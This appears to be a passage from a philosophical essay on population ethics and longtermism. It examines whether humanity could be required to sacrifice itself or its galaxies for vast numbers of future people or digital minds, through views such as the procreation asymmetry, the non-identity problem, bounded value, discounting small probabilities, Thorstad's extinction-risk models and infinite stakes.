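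A population that large will always include some terrible lives. If these lives make an outcome worse but happy lives don't make it better, the best future has no people in it, and humanity needs a moral permission to keep having children. Suppose that childlessness would deprive each living person of a tenth of the value of a life, and that a terrible life is as bad as an ordinary life is good. The total loss to living people, C, is then 800 million lives, and k would have to be about 39 to permit a future with 30 billion cases of Tay-Sachs.

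John Broome has raised the complication that preventing suffering on this scale would also change how many happy people exist. If extra happy lives are neutral, that change might mean that neither future is better than the other and that they are not equally good either. Mogensen doubts that this affects his examples. If it did, he thinks it would cast more doubt on the asymmetry than on the importance of preventing billions of terrible lives.

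The asymmetry also does not discount the lives of minds that already exist. If 10¹⁶ digital minds are running and will shut down without humanity's energy, humanity again needs a multiplier of 1.25 million to justify keeping that energy. Humanity might therefore be free to refuse to create these minds, but required to die for them if someone else created them.

The stakes can still be large if we judge outcomes by average welfare. On that view, a larger population is no better unless average welfare is higher. But when a choice affects how well people live and not how many there are, we divide both the gain to others and the loss to humanity by the same number of people, so the ratio of G to C stays the same. Mogensen gives an example with a trillion people in all of history, each with a welfare of 10. We can either cure 1,000 people whose welfare would otherwise be zero, or take a small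 chance of making the 900 billion people still to be born 1 per cent better off. The second option is better if the chance is greater than about one in nine million.

On a more radical view, populations of different sizes are never better or worse than each other. Since nearly every large decision changes the size of the future population, this would eliminate most astronomical stakes. Mogensen objects that the view also implies that a population of blissful people is no better than a slightly larger one in which everyone only suffers.

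### Better lives for different people

The non-identity problem arises because we can often improve the future only by changing who lives in it. A policy with lasting effects changes when people meet and conceive, so after a few centuries almost everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Nobody in the worse future without the policy can complain that it would have made her better off, since she would never have been born.

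One response is to deny that the happier future is better. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows the drawbacks of this response. In a small example of the argument, 0 stands for an okay life and 1 for a great one.

| Outcome | Person alive now | People born later |
|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Great future | 0 | Cara 1, Dan 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | Ann 1, Ben 0 |

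The last two outcomes each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who lives which life. The rearranged outcome contains the same people as the great present and is better for Ann and worse for nobody, so it is the better of the two. If "better than" is transitive, the great future is better than the great present. To avoid this conclusion, we must say that people's identities matter, that helping Ann at nobody's expense is no improvement, or that "better than" isn't transitive.

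Mogensen avoids these problems because he accepts that the happier future is better and denies only that anyone must bring it about. In his main example, Hiroko has an infection that will clear within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes for the example that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who doubt this to substitute another condition. It would be better if she waited, but he argues that she may not have to.

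Mogensen compares two other choices. Hiroko could permissibly have a blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have a sighted one. It is then puzzling why she may not have the blind child instead of the sighted one. Mogensen doesn't treat this as a proof, since permissibility isn't always transitive, but he thinks that anyone who says she must wait owes an explanation.

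The obvious explanation is that remaining childless would be a great sacrifice for Hiroko, whereas waiting a year would not. Mogensen replies that even if she would be equally happy without children, she still seems free to have the blind child. Elizabeth Harman suggests instead that Hiroko would harm her child by creating it blind when she could create a child with the same benefits without the harm. But a doctor who can save only one of two patients isn't obliged to choose the one who will have the less painful recovery.

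Mogensen then argues that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so every time she faces the same choice, and may resolve in advance to do so. The value lost grows with each repetition, so it can become as large as we like without creating an obligation to wait. This step is open to doubt, because her reasons to wait may be like Noggle's imperfect duty to help others, which would allow her to pass up any one opportunity but not all of them.

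Even people who think she must wait may not think anyone has to create unusually happy beings. Mogensen observes that hardly anyone would require her to wait a year for a child with *better* than normal eyesight. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their lives will raise them further above what we consider normal. Digital minds with extraordinary capacities for happiness would also be above that level, so an obligation to create them instead of humans is particularly hard to defend.

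He suggests that the value of a new happy life can *justify* creating it but can never *require* us to, whereas the reason not to create a miserable life can require us to refrain. Unlike the asymmetry, this view lets the happy lives in humanity's future justify continuing the species, even though some of its members will suffer terribly. It also removes new happy lives from the test G ≤ kC, since G should include only benefits that can make helping obligatory. As on Unruh's view, humanity would then be permitted to leave a galaxy idle instead of making room for new happy minds, but not to ignore suffering it could prevent.

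### Value that levels off

Impartial value might instead level off as the population grows. Suppose that n equally good lives have a total value of

V(n) = Bn/(B + n).

One life on its own is worth almost exactly 1, B lives are worth half of B, and no number of lives is worth as much as B. If B is 10¹² and there is nobody elsewhere, the lives that could replace humanity's are together worth just under 10¹², whether there are 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² of them. With a multiplier of 125, eight billion people may therefore refuse to die for them.

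A problem arises when people already live elsewhere, because the amount one more life adds to the total, about B²/(B + n)², depends on how many others there are.

| Number of other lives | Impartial value of saving one stranger |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.98 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁵² | 10⁻⁸⁰ |

If 10¹⁶ people live in distant galaxies, saving a stranger is worth only a hundred-millionth of a life. In Parfit's example, losing his umbrella is a ten-millionth as bad for a man as dying. He could then keep the umbrella and let ten strangers die, even with a multiplier of 1, which gives his own interests no extra weight. His duty to the strangers would depend on people whom neither he nor they will ever meet, as it does when the band is set as a fraction of the total.

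We could try to fix this by reducing the value of the man's own loss in the same way. He would then have to give up the umbrella again, but humanity would lose its protection. With n lives elsewhere, the largest gain still possible is B²/(B + n), and humanity's loss is C times B²/(B + n)². Dividing one by the other shows that humanity needs a multiplier of

k = (B + n)/C.

If 10¹⁶ people live elsewhere, k is about 1.25 million, and it keeps rising with n. So a bound of this kind can protect humanity in a heavily populated universe only by giving strangers' lives almost no weight compared with the agent's own interests.

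Critics find the dependence on distant lives absurd in itself. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) write in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty can't be trivial merely because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson repeats an older version of the objection, that we shouldn't have to study ancient Egypt to know which of our options is better.

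Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable past. Its people can choose between two options. The first modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was as good as it seems, and the second benefits a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has an upper limit and the past was good, the world is already close to that limit, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The second option could therefore be better, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

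They especially doubt that there is any limit to how bad things can be, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because there have been many others. But if the total value of good lives levels off and the total badness of miserable lives does not, large populations become terrible. If one life in 320,000 were miserable, which is the rate for Tay-Sachs, a population of 10⁵² would include about 3 × 10⁴⁶ miserable lives, while all its happy lives together would be worth less than 10¹². That universe would be far worse than an empty one, even though almost everyone in it was happy. Humanity would have good reason not to hand over its galaxies to such a population, and equally good reason not to settle them itself.

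### Ignoring very small chances

In Mogensen's extinction cases, G is large only because we multiply an enormous number of lives by a tiny probability. If we ignored chances below one in a million, G would be zero in those cases and nobody would be morally required to die. This would not affect cases where 10¹⁶ others are certain to gain.

Beckstead and Thomas explain why it is hard to find a good rule for small chances. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives her 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but her chance of receiving them is less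 than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

There are three ways to respond. A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series, which means giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one. On a *timid* theory, at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a minute loss of probability. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive.

The reasoning behind timidity also applies to modest prizes that we will probably not win, where it seems less reasonable than it might when the first prize is already enormous. Suppose that a machine has a 10 per cent chance of starting, and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can modify it so that, if it starts, it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people otherwise. That is surely an improvement. She can then raise the larger figure to 100,000 and lower the smaller one to 998, and so on. After 1,000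 changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and saves nobody otherwise. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000, although every change looked clearly worthwhile.

For anyone who ranks options by expected value, being timid amounts to accepting an upper limit on value, which has the problems already described. Another way to be timid is to ignore small chances, but this makes G jump at the threshold. Suppose 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, and we ignore chances below one in a million and count larger ones in full. If someone's death would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 in a million, G is zero. If it would lower the risk by 1.1 in a million, G is 11 billion lives, and she may refuse only if her multiplier is at least 11 billion.

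A threshold also protects individuals better than it protects humanity, because chances too small to count separately can count together, as in Huemer's example of the two artists. If a million people could each give up their life to lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million, each could refuse. But together they would lower it by ten percentage points, so 10¹⁵ lives are at stake if humanity decides as a group.

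Wilkinson compares a certain benefit to everyone alive with a chance of at most one in 1,000 of improving the distant future. A critic who denies that the second could be better, however large the future benefit, must accept timidity, give up transitivity, or deny that a great future would be better than a great present if both were certain. Someone who ignores only chances below one in a billion can still accept Wilkinson's conclusion. To resist it by ignoring small chances, she would have to ignore chances as high as one in 1,000, and people take precautions against smaller risks every day.

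He also argues from the point of view of future people. Suppose the same people will exist whatever we do. We can give all of them great lives for certain, or give them a one in 1,000 chance of fantastic lives and otherwise okay ones. If the difference in welfare between a fantastic life and a great one is more than 999 times the difference between a great life and an okay one, the gamble gives each of them higher expected welfare. A critic who rejects the gamble must either choose the worse prospect for every person affected or deny that expected welfare is the right measure of a person's prospects. The second option seems quite reasonable here, since many people would take the certain great life for themselves.

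Wilkinson's conclusions are about which prospects are better, so someone can accept all of them and still claim that she is permitted not to choose the best. But if she accepts them, she can't use small probabilities to keep G low. How much difference small probabilities make also depends on the facts. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares a future in which humanity settles space with one in which it stays on Earth, and allows for how hard it is to have a lasting influence on either. He finds that, on some plausible views about the world, the case for prioritising the far future depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

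### A future that probably won't last

Thorstad argues that the expected numbers are too high even if we accept total utilitarianism and count every small chance. Some people believe both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing this risk has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this is only four times the value of one century, because humanity probably won't survive for long.

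Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the risk in each later century at r. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the future, which comes to v/r. The reduction is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk completely would gain only v, the value of one century.

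This makes a great difference to Mogensen's examples. Suppose that a century contains 10 billion lives and the risk is 20 per cent. Lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 500 lives, so someone could refuse to die for this if her multiplier were at least 500, instead of over 100 million. If her death would lower the risk by only 10⁻²⁰, the gain would be less than a billionth of a life, and she could refuse with a multiplier of 1. But if the risk were only 0.1 per cent a century, she would need a multiplier of at least 100,000 to refuse the first sacrifice.

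The stakes become much larger again if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20 per cent for some time and then falls.

| Length of the dangerous period | If later risk is 1% a century | If later risk is 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

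With a dangerous period of two centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent, someone would need a multiplier of about 800,000 to refuse to die for a reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far that soon. He finds little evidence that humanity will quickly become wise enough to manage dangerous technologies, and he argues that settling nearby planets would offer little protection against engineered pandemics or hostile machines. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This omission is significant if the beings who want humanity's resources are advanced AI systems. Wilkinson thinks that Chappell has answered Thorstad's case against a vast expected future.

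Thorstad concludes that if existential risk is high and will remain high, reducing it and saving for the distant future both become less important, so consequentialists may do better to help people alive now. They would then avoid the stronger objection that their theory requires sacrifices for an astronomical future, but they would still face the older objection that it requires the rich to give most of what they have to the poor.

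The argument also helps humanity less when the choice is about who gets to use a galaxy. If humans and digital minds face the same risk of extinction, neither can expect to use the galaxy for long, so C and G fall together and their ratio stays the same. A high risk helps humanity only when its sacrifice would come now and the benefits much later.

### Infinite stakes

Some philosophers suggest that humanity's survival could have infinite value. Thorstad questions this because humans could only ever reach a finite amount of space, but we can't be certain that an infinite future is impossible. On a reckless theory, even a minute chance of an infinite future is decisive. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of some finite prize is worth more than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be worth at least as much. Humanity would then have to give up everything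 for even the smallest chance of an infinite gain to others, and no finite multiplier on its own interests would let it refuse.

If humanity also had a chance of an infinite future, C would be infinite too, and the ratio of G to C would have no definite value. An expected value can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, gives a one in two chance of 2 units, a one in four chance of 4 units, a one in eight chance of 8 units, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A gamble that always gives one unit more is better, but its expected value is also infinite. If C and G were the expected values of two such gambles, we couldn't tell from the totals whether G was more than ten times C.

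Infinite populations cause a further conflict. Suppose infinitely many people have great lives and infinitely many have okay ones. If we turn one okay life into a great one, there are still infinitely many of each, so we can match every person before the change with someone equally well off after it. If identities don't matter, the two outcomes are equally good. But the change helped someone and hurt nobody, so the new outcome should be better. Wilkinson notes that we can keep both principles if we allow only rearrangements that move finitely many people.

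That restriction is enough when a choice affects only finitely many people, because G and C measure differences and the infinitely many unaffected lives cancel out. When a choice affects infinitely many people on both sides, we need another rule. If humans would lose 1 unit every century and others would gain 100, we could compare the totals up to each date. At every date, others would have gained 100 times as much as humans had lost, so a multiplier of 10 would require humanity to give way and a multiplier of 1,000 would not. But suppose infinitely many humans would each lose one unit and infinitely many digital minds would each gain one, with no natural order in which to count them. We could pair each human with one digital mind, which makes the ratio 1, or with a thousand, which makes it 1,000. With a multiplier of 10, humanity may refuse on the first pairing but must give way on the second.
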